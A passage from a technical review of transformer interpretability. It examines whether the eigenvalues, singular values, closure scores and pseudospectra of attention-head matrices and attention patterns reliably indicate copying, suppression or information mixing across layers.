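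There is little direct evidence for this. The eigenvectors seemed more likely than others from the same head to be reversed between opposites, but the researcher described this as anecdotal, and attempts to manipulate the directions were inconclusive. Such manipulations are hard to interpret anyway when the matrix is non-normal, because projecting one eigenvector out of the input also removes part of any other eigenvector that overlaps with it. Ablating whole heads gave stronger evidence of their role. In two of the four models tested, removing the head with the best antonym score damaged the prediction of opposites more than removing any other head.

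Even if the hypothesis is right, these eigenvalues don't necessarily indicate suppression. We can see this by comparing three circuits in a toy model where "hot" and "cold" each have their own coordinate. To calculate probabilities, we assume there is a third word that the head doesn't affect. All three words start with the same logit, so each starts at 33 percent.

| Circuit | Eigenvalue for hot − cold | Eigenvalue for hot + cold | Attending to "hot" adds to "hot", "cold" | Resulting probability of "hot", "cold" |
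|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses the word | −1 | −1 | −1, 0 | 16%, 42% |
| Predicts the opposite | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 21%, 58% |
| Does half of each | −1 | 0 | −½, ½ | 19%, 51% |

All three matrices reverse the difference between "hot" and "cold", so each has an eigenvalue of −1. The circuit that predicts the opposite never lowers the logit of "hot", which loses probability only because "cold" gains it. All three matrices are symmetric, so non-normality does not cause this ambiguity. A head that *lowers* the logit of a word's opposite, with rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), has an eigenvalue of +1 for the same difference.

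A head that only swapped opposites would have a positive eigenvalue of the same size for each negative one. The largest eigenvalues in the observed spectra are negative, so these spectra may be closer to that of a mixed circuit, which lowers a word's own logit while raising its opposite's. One head in Pythia-2.8b behaves this way.

### What singular vectors and token tests would add

In a non-normal matrix, an eigenvalue near −1 need not mean an exact reversal. For example, a head that reads one direction, triples it and writes the result at 109 degrees to the input has an eigenvalue of about −1, but its singular value is 3 and its left and right singular vectors are 109 degrees apart, not 180.

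Finding out what a head does to meaning would require translating both singular vectors into tokens. In an antonym head, words with positive weights in the vector it reads should have negative weights in the vector it writes. Campregher and colleagues listed tokens for only one side of the decomposition in several heads of Pythia-6.9B. For one head that works against stated false answers, the lists contained mainly places and languages. Such lists identify a topic but not whether the head promotes or suppresses it.

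Direct token tests are simpler. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) tested every head in six models for 20 relations, including antonyms. They counted a head as an antonym head if, for at least 15 percent of the word pairs, the antonym was among the ten tokens whose logits it raised most (25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies). Each model had between 5 and 15 such heads. Random matrices with the same means and standard deviations as the real ones produced no heads for any relation in five of the models. In GPT-2 xl they produced 5, compared with 250 from the real matrices.

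Elhelo and Geva also reversed the signs to look for suppression. They found up to four heads per model that suppress the opposites of the words they read, as in the positive-eigenvalue case above. In GPT-2 small, both negative name movers counted as name-suppressing heads under the reversed test, which agrees with the other evidence on L10H7. Both heads also implement other relations, so "suppression" is an incomplete label even for them.

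To check that these results hold when the models run, they compared each head's antonym score from the weights with its outputs on short prompts. The correlations across heads ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 in the five models for which they report them. For copy suppression, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.85. Running both tests on the same antonym head would show whether it suppresses the original word, promotes the opposite or does both.

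### When negative eigenvalues justify the word "suppression"

A head can suppress some tokens and promote others, so a claim about its effect has to specify the inputs. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B, L24H5, that favours the stated false answer when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. Its average effect on the difference between the two answers' logits was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78. A trace, which is also an average, could hide the same kind of split. The claim that a head suppresses place names therefore needs to be tested on place names, with vectors like those the head receives.

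To suppress a token in the output, a head has to lower that token's logit relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Negative eigenvalues don't guarantee this, even in a normal matrix. For example, the symmetric circuit with rows (−1, −3) and (−3, −10) has eigenvalues of about −0.09 and −10.9. Attending to token 1 lowers its own logit by 1 but token 2's by 3, so token 1's probability rises from 50 to 88 percent. The eigenvalues would be enough if the circuit were close to a negative multiple of the identity when restricted to the tokens in question.

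Finally, the head has to attend to the token when the model might otherwise predict it. L10H7 does, but a different head might have the same OV matrix and attend to other tokens. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose suppression takes place in the attention scores. They gave the model 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, one of them wrongly. In 98 percent of cases, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. Its query and key matrices turned a positive similarity between a country and its cities (an average cosine of 0.17) into a negative one (−0.47). This reduces how much the head reads from the country's own cities, which is different from lowering their logits. If its OV circuit opposed the tokens it attended to, the head would suppress the foreign city and have little effect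 on the others.

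## Heads that nearly map their own output back to itself

The eigenvalues of an OV matrix measure how much of its own output a head would read back. In most heads, different parts of the output would return with different factors. Feng and Li looked for heads in which everything returns with the same factor. They write a head's OV matrix as T, and for such a head

T² = αT

for a single number α. Whatever vector Tx the head writes, a second application of T turns it into αTx, so every non-zero output is an eigenvector with eigenvalue α. They call this property scaled idempotence, after idempotent matrices, which satisfy T² = T. If eigenvalues describe any head well, they should describe this kind.

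### The closure score and the return gain

Trained heads satisfy the equation only approximately. The closure score measures how close they come:

closure score = ⟨T², T⟩² / (‖T²‖_F² ‖T‖_F²).

⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and B. The score is the squared cosine of the angle between T² and T, treated as long vectors. It is 1 if T² is an exact multiple of T and 0 if the two are perpendicular. The best-fitting α is ⟨T², T⟩/‖T‖_F², and one minus the score is the share of the squared norm of T² that this fit misses. Feng and Li treat a score of 0.9 or more as strong closure, which is a fairly loose standard because T² can still differ from αT by up to 32 percent of its norm.

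The score ignores scale, so a head could score highly while reading back almost none of its own output. The return gain, ‖T²‖_F/‖T‖_F, detects such cases. In a strong head, this gain exceeds the size of α by at most about 5 percent.

Exact closure has a simple condition. Since T = W_O W_V,

T² − αT = W_O (W_V W_O − αI) W_V,

and if both factors have full rank, the right-hand side is zero only when W_V W_O = αI. The non-zero eigenvalues of T are those of W_V W_O, so all of them equal α. Unless α is zero, the OV matrix has an eigenvalue copying score of exactly 1 or −1.

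The same condition describes what the head does in a single application. Suppose it attends from position i to position j with weight a, and ignore layer normalisation. The head adds aTx_j to the residual stream at i, so the value vector that W_V would extract there changes from W_V x_i to

W_V x_i + aα W_V x_j.

An exactly closed head therefore scales the attended position's value vector by aα and adds the result to the destination's value vector. If α is negative, this amounts to subtraction.

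### An oblique projection, and why orientation matters

The matrix T with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) sends (x, y) to (x + y, 0). Applying it again changes nothing, so T² = T and α = 1. T is an oblique projection because it moves points onto the horizontal axis along the direction (1, −1) instead of at right angles to the axis. Every exactly closed head with a non-zero α is a multiple of a projection, usually an oblique one.

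This T reads the direction (1, 1)/√2 and writes along (1, 0), 45 degrees away. Its non-zero eigenvalue is 1, its non-zero singular value is √2, and its departure from normality is 0.71.

Feng and Li separate the angles between reading and writing from what the head does between them. They choose an orthonormal basis for the subspace a head reads and another for the subspace it writes to, matched so that each read direction overlaps with only one write direction. The diagonal matrix D holds the cosines of the angles between the partners. The transport core K maps coordinates in the read basis to coordinates in the write basis. With Q_V and Q_O for the two bases,

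T = Q_O K Q_Vᵀ and T² = Q_O (KDK) Q_Vᵀ.

KDK contains D because the angles between the two subspaces determine how much of its own output the head reads. In the example, D is 0.707 and K is 1.414, so KDK is also 1.414 and the head maps its own output back to itself.

Any head that reads only one direction maps its output back to itself in this way, unless it writes at right angles to what it reads. With two read directions, the result depends on K. For example, a head in a four-dimensional stream could have read directions that each lie 60 degrees from their partners, so D is half the identity, and both non-zero singular values equal to 1. Four possible cores would then give very different heads.

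| Core K | What it does | Non-zero eigenvalues of T | Closure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Sends each read direction to its partner | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | Does the same with both signs reversed | −0.5 and −0.5 | 1 |
| Rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) | Reverses one sign only | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |
| Rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) | Swaps the partners and reverses one sign | 0.5i and −0.5i | 0 |

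All four heads have the same singular values, the same angles and a return gain of 0.5. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scores how strongly one component reads what another writes by dividing the norm of their product by the product of their norms. This score would also be the same for all four heads if each were treated as both writer and reader, but their eigenvalues distinguish them.

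### How many trained heads come close

Feng and Li computed the closure score for all 15,936 heads of six language models with between 2.8 and 235 billion parameters.

| Model | Heads | Median closure score | Heads at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.49 | 72 (7.03%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 0.28 | 67 (5.82%) |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 0.32 | 72 (7.03%) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1,600 | 0.53 | 128 (8.00%) |
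| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 0.27 | 204 (3.98%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 6,016 | 0.28 | 338 (5.62%) |

The null comparison pairs each head's output matrix with the value matrix of another head in the same layer, which keeps the trained factors and breaks only their pairing. No mismatched head reached 0.75, and the median scores were between 0.00005 and 0.00014. Independent random factors would average about one over the square of the head dimension, or 0.00006 for a dimension of 128, so mismatched heads score about as low as random ones. Low rank alone therefore doesn't explain the strong heads. The medians in the table are thousands of times higher than the null's, so even ordinary heads write partly in the directions they read from.

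Negligible outputs do not explain the strong heads' scores. Of the 881 strong heads, 880 have a higher return gain than the median head of their own model. The strong heads' median return gain ranges from 0.032 to 2.51 across the six models, but these differences are harder to interpret, because doubling W_O doubles the gain and later normalisation may undo much of the change.

In the three largest models, between 69 and 76 percent of the strong heads have a negative α. The closure score doesn't show this because it squares the cosine. These heads write something close to a negative multiple of what they read, and researchers usually interpret the resulting spectrum as suppression. By contrast, most heads in the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied appeared to copy. The two results concern different matrices, since Elhage and colleagues included the embedding and unembedding,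 but they are a reason not to assume that a head copies because one kind of eigenvalue dominates.

A negative α determines only how the head affects the content it reads. If the destination already holds the same content as the attended position, the head removes some of it. If not, the head adds a negative version that later layers can read. Whether either effect lowers the attended token's logit depends on the unembedding and everything downstream, as the tests of L10H7 showed.

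### A scramble that keeps every singular value

To test whether singular values and angles could account for closure, Feng and Li altered the transport cores of all 7,304 heads in nine trained models. For each head, they randomly reordered the rows and columns of K and flipped some of their signs, so that a strength that had connected one read direction to one write direction now connected a different pair, possibly with the opposite sign. This change preserves every singular value, the norm, the subspaces that the head reads and writes, and all the angles between them.

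Scrambling the core lowered the median closure score from 0.336 to 0.0001. For 98.64 percent of heads, the trained core scored higher than the typical scrambled one, and the median difference was positive in all 268 layers. None of the 58,432 scrambled versions reached 0.85. The highest-scoring one came from a head that reads almost a single direction, where closure is nearly automatic. Excluding the strong heads, 98.54 percent still scored higher before scrambling, so the result didn't depend on them.

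When two angles are equal or nearly equal, the matched directions are not unique, so reordering them depends on an arbitrary choice of basis. Feng and Li therefore repeated the test with random rotations instead of reorderings, which removes this dependence. The median was again close to zero, at 0.00017.

Singular values thus cannot show whether a head returns what it reads, even when combined with every angle between its read and write subspaces. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply whole numbers modulo 165. They describe one head's OV matrix as an idempotent projection that selects the content relevant to the answer, because 4 of its 32 singular values account for 95 percent of its variance and its main directions line up with those of the number embeddings. This evidence shows that the head handles only a few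 relevant directions, but a head that permuted those directions or reversed half of them could meet both conditions too. Checking whether T² = T would test the projection claim directly. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

A random scramble almost never produces a high closure score, but a deliberate search can. Feng and Li held each head's singular values and angles fixed and searched for the core with the highest closure score. For heads sampled without regard to their scores, the search reached a median above 0.8 in every layer, including 82 layers with no strong heads. It brought 291 of the sampled heads to at least 0.9, and 87.3 percent of those scored below 0.9 as trained.

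The training history of three smaller models fits this account. In OLMo-1B and Pythia-2.8B, the heads that ended up strong began with almost the same attainable score as matched ordinary heads in the same layers. By the end of training, the median closure scores of the two groups differed by 0.41 in OLMo-1B and 0.37 in Pythia-2.8B, while their attainable scores differed by less than 0.09. Training changed the orientation of the cores much more than it changed what their singular values and angles allowed. Feng and Li chose the groups by their final scores, so the comparison doesn't explain why only some heads closed.

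### How far α is right about size

For an exactly closed head of full rank, K must equal αD⁻¹. The head's non-zero singular values are therefore |α|/cos θ, one for each angle θ between a read direction and its partner. None can be smaller than |α|, so the eigenvalue's magnitude is a lower bound on how much the head amplifies anything in the read subspace. It understates the singular values by factors that depend only on the angles. In the oblique projection above, the angle is 45 degrees, so the eigenvalue understates the amplification by a factor of √2.

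If a unit input x lies entirely in the subspace the head reads, the dot product of x with Tx equals α, so the sign of α shows whether the output points towards or against x. This can fail for inputs that extend outside the read subspace. The oblique projection sends (1, −2) to (−1, 0), which points against the input although α is 1, because the part of (1, −2) outside the read subspace overlaps with what the head writes. A residual stream usually extends far outside one head's read subspace, so a positive α doesn't guarantee that the output points towards the whole vector at the attended position.

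Feng and Li do not report the ratio between singular values and α, but one of their measurements determines something close to it. In seven models whose heads share value matrices, they compared each strong head with Π, the orthogonal projection onto the subspace it reads. The median squared cosine between T and Π ranged from 0.449 to 0.639 across models.

This number can be rewritten. T ignores everything outside the read subspace, so TΠ = T and ⟨T, Π⟩ is the trace of T. For a head of dimension r, the squared norm of Π is r. The squared cosine is therefore

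(tr T)² / (r ‖T‖_F²).

The trace is r times the mean of the r eigenvalues that can be non-zero, and ‖T‖_F² is r times the mean squared singular value. The expression therefore equals the squared mean eigenvalue divided by the mean squared singular value. Taking the square root shows that the median strong head's root-mean-square singular value is 1.25 to 1.5 times the size of its mean eigenvalue. If all the head's angles were equal, they would be between 37 and 48 degrees.

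This estimate of how far α understates the head's typical gain is idealised because it replaces the mean eigenvalue with α. The two are equal when closure is exact, but they can differ at a score of 0.9. Suppose only half of a head's directions carry any weight, and those close exactly. The mean over all r eigenvalues is then α/2, and the estimate is too high by a factor of √2 for the directions that carry weight.

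Individual eigenvalues are less certain than their mean. For example, a head might have evenly scaled factors, a closure score of exactly 0.9 and a dimension of 128. If its deviation from exact closure is spread out at random, the eigenvalues lie in a disc of radius |α|/3 around α and all have the same sign. If the deviation is concentrated in one direction, it can move a single eigenvalue by almost 3.8|α|, enough to reverse its sign.

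Even so, the size of the eigenvalues in these heads roughly matches how much the heads amplify. By contrast, in an untrained head with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, the root-mean-square singular value is about 4.9 times the root-mean-square eigenvalue. The eigenvalue copying score does not identify the same heads as the closure score. The partly aligned head constructed earlier had a copying score of 0.90, but its closure score would be only between 0.5 and 0.6. A researcher who wants to rely on the size of the eigenvalues should therefore compute the closure score too.

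### Closure without repetition or token copying

A standard transformer never applies T twice in a row. Feng and Li say they have no evidence that a forward pass composes these matrices with themselves, or that a model's predictions depend on closure. They did find that closure holds for the vectors that heads actually write, not only on average over all possible directions. In four models, they recorded the outputs of 542 heads on Wikipedia passages and applied each head's T to its own outputs. The median squared cosine between an output and the result was between 0.84 and 0.89 for high-closure heads, and about 0.01 for low-closure heads in the same layers.

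ALBERT, a model that uses one layer's weights at every depth, is closer to the repeated case. A head there reads its own output from the previous pass, along with everything else in the stream. If a position attended only to itself and the rest of the layer did nothing, an exactly closed head would multiply the value vector it reads there by 1 + α on each pass, so an α of −0.5 would halve it each time. A LessWrong post on token clustering, *Part 1*, found that token vectors collapsed together more slowly in a larger ALBERT model than in a smaller one, and attributed the speed to the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the value matrix. The comparison covers two models and leaves out W_O, so it is only weak support for reading eigenvalues as growth rates, even in ALBERT.

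Shared value matrices lead to another kind of composition. Suppose heads i and j share W_V and head j closes exactly. Then

T_i T_j = W_O,i (W_V W_O,j) W_V = α_j T_i,

so head j passes its factor on to any head that shares its value matrix. In general, the eigenvalues of two matrices don't determine the effect of their product, but here a single number does. Feng and Li tested 1,458 such products in seven models. Using the α of head j without refitting it, the equation accounted for a median of 91 to 94 percent of the product's squared norm. The heads involved were not duplicates of one another. However, heads that share a value matrix sit in the same layer and run in parallel, so an ordinary forward pass does not compute these products either.

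Closure is also different from copying tokens. A closed head preserves the value vector, which might encode grammatical number or the topic of a passage and contain little information about which token is present. A head can also copy tokens without being closed. For example, if a previous-token head wrote only into directions it does not read, T² would be zero and the closure score would be undefined.

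### What researchers have measured of non-normality

The squared cosines also limit how non-normal the strong heads can be. The squared magnitudes of r eigenvalues add up to at least the squared trace divided by r, so in the median strong head the eigenvalues account for at least 0.449 to 0.639 of the squared Frobenius norm, depending on the model. Its departure from normality is therefore at most 0.60 to 0.74, whereas for random factors of similar size it would be about 0.99. The squared cosines give no comparable bound for the ordinary heads, which are the large majority in every model.

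A literature search in December 2026 found no published work that reports the departure from normality or the pseudospectrum of a trained language model's OV matrices. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* applies these tools to attention patterns, and Fernando and Guitchounts study the non-normality of whole layers. The closest measurement for individual heads is in *SAKI-RoPE*, where Zhang (2026) computed the departure from normality of the QK matrices for every head of five models. The median was between 0.975 and 0.984 in four of the models and 0.948 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

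Training seems to have made the typical QK matrix slightly more normal, though Zhang calls these matrices extremely non-normal. The median departure in LLaMA-3.1-8B is 0.982, while random query and key matrices of the same size would have a departure of about 0.992. The eigenvalues account for about 3.6 percent of the trained matrices' squared norm and 1.6 percent of the random ones'. Zhang attributes DeepSeek-V2-Lite's lower departure to the narrow bottleneck through which it compresses its keys, but part of the difference comes from its dimensions, since random matrices with its larger heads and narrower stream would already have a departure of about 0.98.

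Zhang also tested how much the choice between eigenvectors and singular vectors matters in practice. Each key in LLaMA-3.1-8B was compressed from 128 numbers to 32, and the compressed keys were used to identify the 64 positions that a head attends to most. A subspace built from the leading eigenvectors of the QK matrix recovered a median of 32 percent of those positions, and one built from its leading singular vectors recovered 37 percent. Principal component analysis of the keys, which does not use the spectrum of the QK matrix, recovered 75 percent. Zhang's own method, which uses statistics of both queries and keys, recovered 86 percent in the version that accounts for rotary position encoding. Switching from eigenvectors to singular vectors helped only a little here, while using data on the vectors the head actually receives more than doubled the share recovered.

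Even a high departure for OV matrices would not settle whether their eigenvalues are fragile. *Spectra and pseudospectra in the evaluation of material stability* (2024) points out that non-normality does not necessarily make eigenvalues unstable. For example, the oblique projection has a departure of 0.71, which is in the range estimated for strong heads, but adding 0.09 to its lower-left entry moves the eigenvalue from 1 only to 1.08. The same addition moved an eigenvalue of the matrix B from 0.9 to 1.85. For an exactly closed head, a small change of norm ε can move the eigenvalue α by at most about ε/cos θ, where θ is the largest angle between a read direction and its partner. A strong head with moderate angles should therefore have stable eigenvalues, but they would become sensitive if the head wrote even one direction almost at right angles to its partner.

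The missing measurement for OV matrices, their departure from normality, would take little compute because it needs only matrices of the head dimension. The eigenvalues come from W_V W_O, and the squared Frobenius norm is the trace of (W_OᵀW_O)(W_V W_Vᵀ).

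## Attention patterns multiplied across depth

When attention heads in successive layers compose, their attention patterns multiply. If one layer moves information from position 2 to position 5 and the next moves it from position 5 to position 9, the product of their patterns contains the route from 2 to 9. Transient growth could therefore occur in an ordinary forward pass. Li's *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (July 2026) computes pseudospectra and Kreiss constants of attention patterns to look for this growth.

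Unlike an OV matrix, an attention pattern A has one row and one column for each token in the text, and it changes with every input. The study leaves out OV matrices and MLPs, so its results cannot show whether a head copies or suppresses what it reads.

Li recorded the attention patterns of every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B on 8 to 32 passages of 128 tokens. Each passage starts with a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) at position 0.

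### What the causal mask fixes in advance

In these models no position can attend to a later one, so every entry of the attention pattern A above the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which here are the weights of each position's attention to itself. The eigenvalues therefore contain no information about where the rest of the attention goes. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to BOS. Both patterns have one eigenvalue of 1, from BOS attending to itself, and an eigenvalue of 0 for every other position. But applying the second pattern once puts all the weight on BOS, while the first must be applied 127 times before the last of 128 tokens has its weight there.

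A triangular matrix is normal only if it is diagonal. Causal attention patterns are triangular, so any pattern that moves information between positions is non-normal, whether or not the model has been trained.

Position 0 (BOS) can attend only to itself, so the first row of A is always (1, 0, …, 0), and any weight that reaches position 0 stays there. If every other position gives itself a weight below 1, the powers of A approach a matrix P with ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere. P copies the value at position 0 to all n positions, so its largest singular value is √n.

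This determines the Kreiss constant. Near z = 1 the resolvent of A is P/(z − 1) plus a bounded remainder, so multiplying it by |z| − 1 gives a matrix whose norm tends to √n, and the constant is at least √n. The weights in each row of Aᵏ are non-negative and sum to 1, so no row is longer than 1 and no power has a norm above √n. The Kreiss constant never exceeds the largest norm of a power, so it is exactly √n. The raw Kreiss constant of a causal attention pattern therefore depends only on the length of the text, and Li obtained 11.314, the square root of 128, for every trained and every randomised pattern.

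### Subtracting the forced part

To get a more informative matrix, Li subtracts P and studies

A_dev = A − P.

The rows of A sum to 1, so AP = P. The first row of A is (1, 0, …, 0), so PA = P. And P² = P. Expanding the square gives

(A − P)² = A² − AP − PA + P² = A² − P,

and repeating the step gives A_devᵏ = Aᵏ − P for every k ≥ 1. The same cancellation works for a product of different patterns, since they all share P. Powers and products of the deflated matrix, as Li calls A_dev, thus measure how far the mixing still is from sending everything to BOS.

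Row sums limit how much these powers can grow. Let m_i be the total weight that position i gives to anything other than BOS. Row i of A_dev has −m_i in its first column and non-negative entries that sum to m_i in the others, so its length is between m_i and √2 × m_i. Further multiplication cannot raise any m_i, because weight never leaves BOS. For 128 tokens, no power of A_dev can therefore have a norm above √(2 × 127), or about 15.9. For any number of tokens, the norm of a power is at most √2 times the norm of A_dev, so transient growth in the powers of an attention pattern is at most 41 percent over the first application. By comparison, the norm of the constructed matrix B nearly quadrupled.

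### Most heads fall below the null

Because the mask alone makes patterns non-normal, Li compares each one with a null. The row-permutation null shuffles the weights in each row among the positions the mask allows. This preserves each row's concentration but removes any preference for particular positions, such as the previous token or BOS. A head's excess is the logarithm of its deflated Kreiss constant divided by that of its null.

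| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 384 | 1,024 |
| Significantly above the null | 12 | 38 | 2 |
| Significantly below the null | 125 | 330 | 1,021 |
| Median ratio to the null | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Correlation of excess with previous-token attention | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of BOS attention with previous-token attention | −0.52 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

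Most heads in all three models are attention sinks, meaning they give much of their attention to one position, usually BOS, regardless of the text. Li concludes from the low values in the table that sinks act as "transient dampers".

Much of this follows from subtracting P, which is the pattern of a perfect sink, so A_dev is small for any head that resembles one. If every later position gives BOS a weight b, the norms of A_dev and all its powers are at most 15.9 × (1 − b), which is 3.3 for b = 0.79 and 0.5 for b = 0.97. The strongest sinks in GPT-2 have average BOS weights in this range, and Li measured norms below 3 for them. Shuffling the rows moves weight away from BOS, which raises the norm. The comparison with shuffled rows therefore confirms that the heads favour BOS. Testing whether they damp more than this preference explains would require a null that keeps each row's BOS weight and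 shuffles only the rest.

Better evidence that sinks limit mixing comes from running a whole model. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed BOS. This test captures the effects of the OV matrices and MLPs, although removing a token the model expects may also disturb it in other ways. In one Gemma head, they also found that BOS had the smallest value vector, so attending to it added little to the residual stream, which can't be seen from the attention pattern alone.

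Excess correlates consistently with previous-token attention across the three models, but a simpler measurement, attention to BOS, correlates with it nearly as strongly. Heads that attend more to the previous token attend less to BOS (last row of the table). In Llama, only two heads are above the null, so the correlation with excess mainly reflects the ordering of heads below the null.

Even the clearest previous-token head in GPT-2, L4H11, has a median constant of 9.6, barely above its null's 9.1. Its pseudospectrum is more distinctive because it forms a ring near the unit circle, which the null's does not. The ring appears even though the head's eigenvalues, apart from the forced 1, cluster near zero, much as they do for Basak's shift matrix. Li therefore attributes the size of the constant to the concentrated rows and the mask, and only the ring to training.

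These quantities depend on the kind of text a head is given. On ordinary passages, GPT-2's induction heads mostly attend to BOS and have deflated Kreiss constants between 1.0 and 1.6. On repeated random tokens, which give the heads something to match, the constants rise to between 2.0 and 2.8. Part of this rise is again expected when heads stop attending to BOS. Any measure computed from the weights alone, including those based on the OV matrix, would be the same for both kinds of text.

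### Two heads with interior growth

For nearly every head and every randomised pattern, the norm of A_devᵏ is largest at k = 1. Two GPT-2 heads are exceptions. The norm rises to 15.6 at k = 19 for L1H10 and to 15.9 at k = 64 for L11H8. Their deflated Kreiss constants, 14.6 and 15.7, are close to these peaks.

Li used singular vectors to find what grows. In both heads, the input direction that the peak power stretches most is the difference between BOS and the first real token (position 1). The output is almost the same at every later position. Li calls the heads "broadcast amplifiers" of a contrast at the start of the text.

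The peaks nearly reach the limit of 15.9, which is possible only if almost every position has moved almost all its weight to a single position other than BOS, here position 1. The first real token therefore acts as a second sink. If the residual stream holds −1 at BOS and 1 at the first real token, every later position holds about 1 after enough multiplications by such a pattern. The norm is large because 127 positions hold a copy of the same value, not because any single value has grown.

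One eigenvalue of each head must be close to 1, although Li describes the eigenvalues as lying near zero and the growth as invisible to them. Position 1 can attend only to itself and BOS, and any weight it puts on BOS never returns. To keep nearly all the weight through 64 multiplications, it must put almost all of it on itself each time, and that self-weight is one of the head's eigenvalues. This eigenvalue correctly indicates that the contrast persists, but not that the head spreads it over the whole text.

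As with OV matrices, an ordinary forward pass never multiplies either pattern by itself. L11H8 is in GPT-2's last layer, so no attention layer follows it.

### Multiplying the patterns of different layers

To get closer to what the model computes, Li averaged the heads' attention patterns in each layer, subtracted P from each average, and multiplied the results across all layers. The norm of this product measures how much of the differences between positions survives if attention alone moves information. The eigenvalue prediction multiplies the spectral radii of the deflated averages, meaning the sizes of their largest eigenvalues. Each radius here is the largest average weight that any position after BOS gives to itself.

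| | Layers | Measured norm | Eigenvalue prediction | Measured ÷ predicted | Same ratio for the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 4.8 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 9.7 × 10⁻²² | 7.5 × 10⁻³³ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The prediction is too low by a factor of roughly 10⁷ to 10¹¹. The error is this large mostly because it compounds across layers. Spread evenly, it is a factor of about 4 per layer in GPT-2 and about 2 in the other models.

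A product of spectral radii is a heuristic, not a bound, as Li acknowledges. The diagonal of a product of triangular matrices is the entry-by-entry product of their diagonals, so the spectral radius of the whole product is at most the product of the separate radii. A matrix's norm is also at least its spectral radius. The prediction and the measured norm are therefore both at least as large as the spectral radius of the whole product, but this doesn't determine which of them is larger.

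Both kinds of error are easy to produce. If every layer attended only to the previous token, the prediction would be zero from the first layer on, even though the last of 128 tokens would still be 115 positions away from BOS after 12 layers. The ratio would then be infinite, so a very large ratio may indicate little more than weak self-attention. The opposite error can occur with just three tokens and two layers. Suppose the two tokens after BOS attend to themselves with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in one layer and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other, with the remaining weight on BOS. The prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the norm of the product is only 0.16 because neither token after BOS keeps much of its content through both layers.

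The heuristic also errs in both directions for the null, randomised patterns. It is too low by a factor of 4.8 in GPT-2, but too high by a factor of about 1,300 in Pythia and about 17 million in Llama. Li calls it nearly calibrated for randomised patterns, which is fair for GPT-2 but not for the other two models. Training changes the direction and size of an error that is already present with random patterns.

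Li also describes the trained models as preserving differences 10⁷ to 10¹¹ times longer than predicted, but this ratio compares the sizes of the differences at the last layer, not how long they last. In absolute terms, the differences shrink faster in GPT-2 than in its null because the trained heads send weight to BOS sooner. For Llama, whether the difference is 10⁻²¹ or 10⁻³², attention alone would leave every position with practically the same content.

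### What skip connections change

The depth product leaves out the old content that the residual stream carries forward at each position. A common approximation, attention rollout, includes it by replacing each layer's average pattern Ā with ½(I + Ā), which weights the old content and the attention equally. With this change, the norm after GPT-2's 12 layers is 0.41, about 300 times the eigenvalue prediction. This error matters more than the one for the original product because the norm is no longer negligible.

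The deflated product is still quite small. Its first column contains each position's remaining weight on anything other than BOS, and the length of that column is at most 0.41, so the root-mean-square remaining weight across 127 positions is at most 3.6 percent. Li takes the result to show that skip connections prevent a collapse, but by this calculation over 96 percent of a typical position's content would come from BOS.

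The half-and-half weighting is probably at fault. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, compared products of this kind with the measured influence of each input token on the final prediction. They tested ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They judged the fit by how far the predicted influence would have to move along the text, as a share of its length, to match the measured influence.

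| Weight of attention in each layer | Mean distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| Fixed at one half | 0.60 |
| Estimated from the sizes of the stream and the attention update | 0.09 |

Adding a skip connection with a fixed weight barely reduced the error, while estimating the weight for each layer removed about 85 percent of it. For models with rotary position encoding, the patterns also included the effect of the value and output projections. None of Li's three models is among the ten, but the result suggests that a depth product needs realistic skip weights before its spectrum or any other property describes a working model.

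Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives an example of a product that predicts a collapse that does not happen in the model. In DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model, the half-weight rollout gives every image patch almost the same mixture of inputs. Yet the model's patch features are good enough to label individual pixels, which would be impossible if the patches had become interchangeable.

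Rola's analysis also uses the Dobrushin coefficient, which, unlike eigenvalues, gives a valid bound when multiplying patterns from different layers. A pattern's coefficient is half the sum of absolute differences between its two most different rows. It is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when two rows have no overlap. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. This bound was 5 to 30 times too large for the three DINOv2 models on which Rola tested it.

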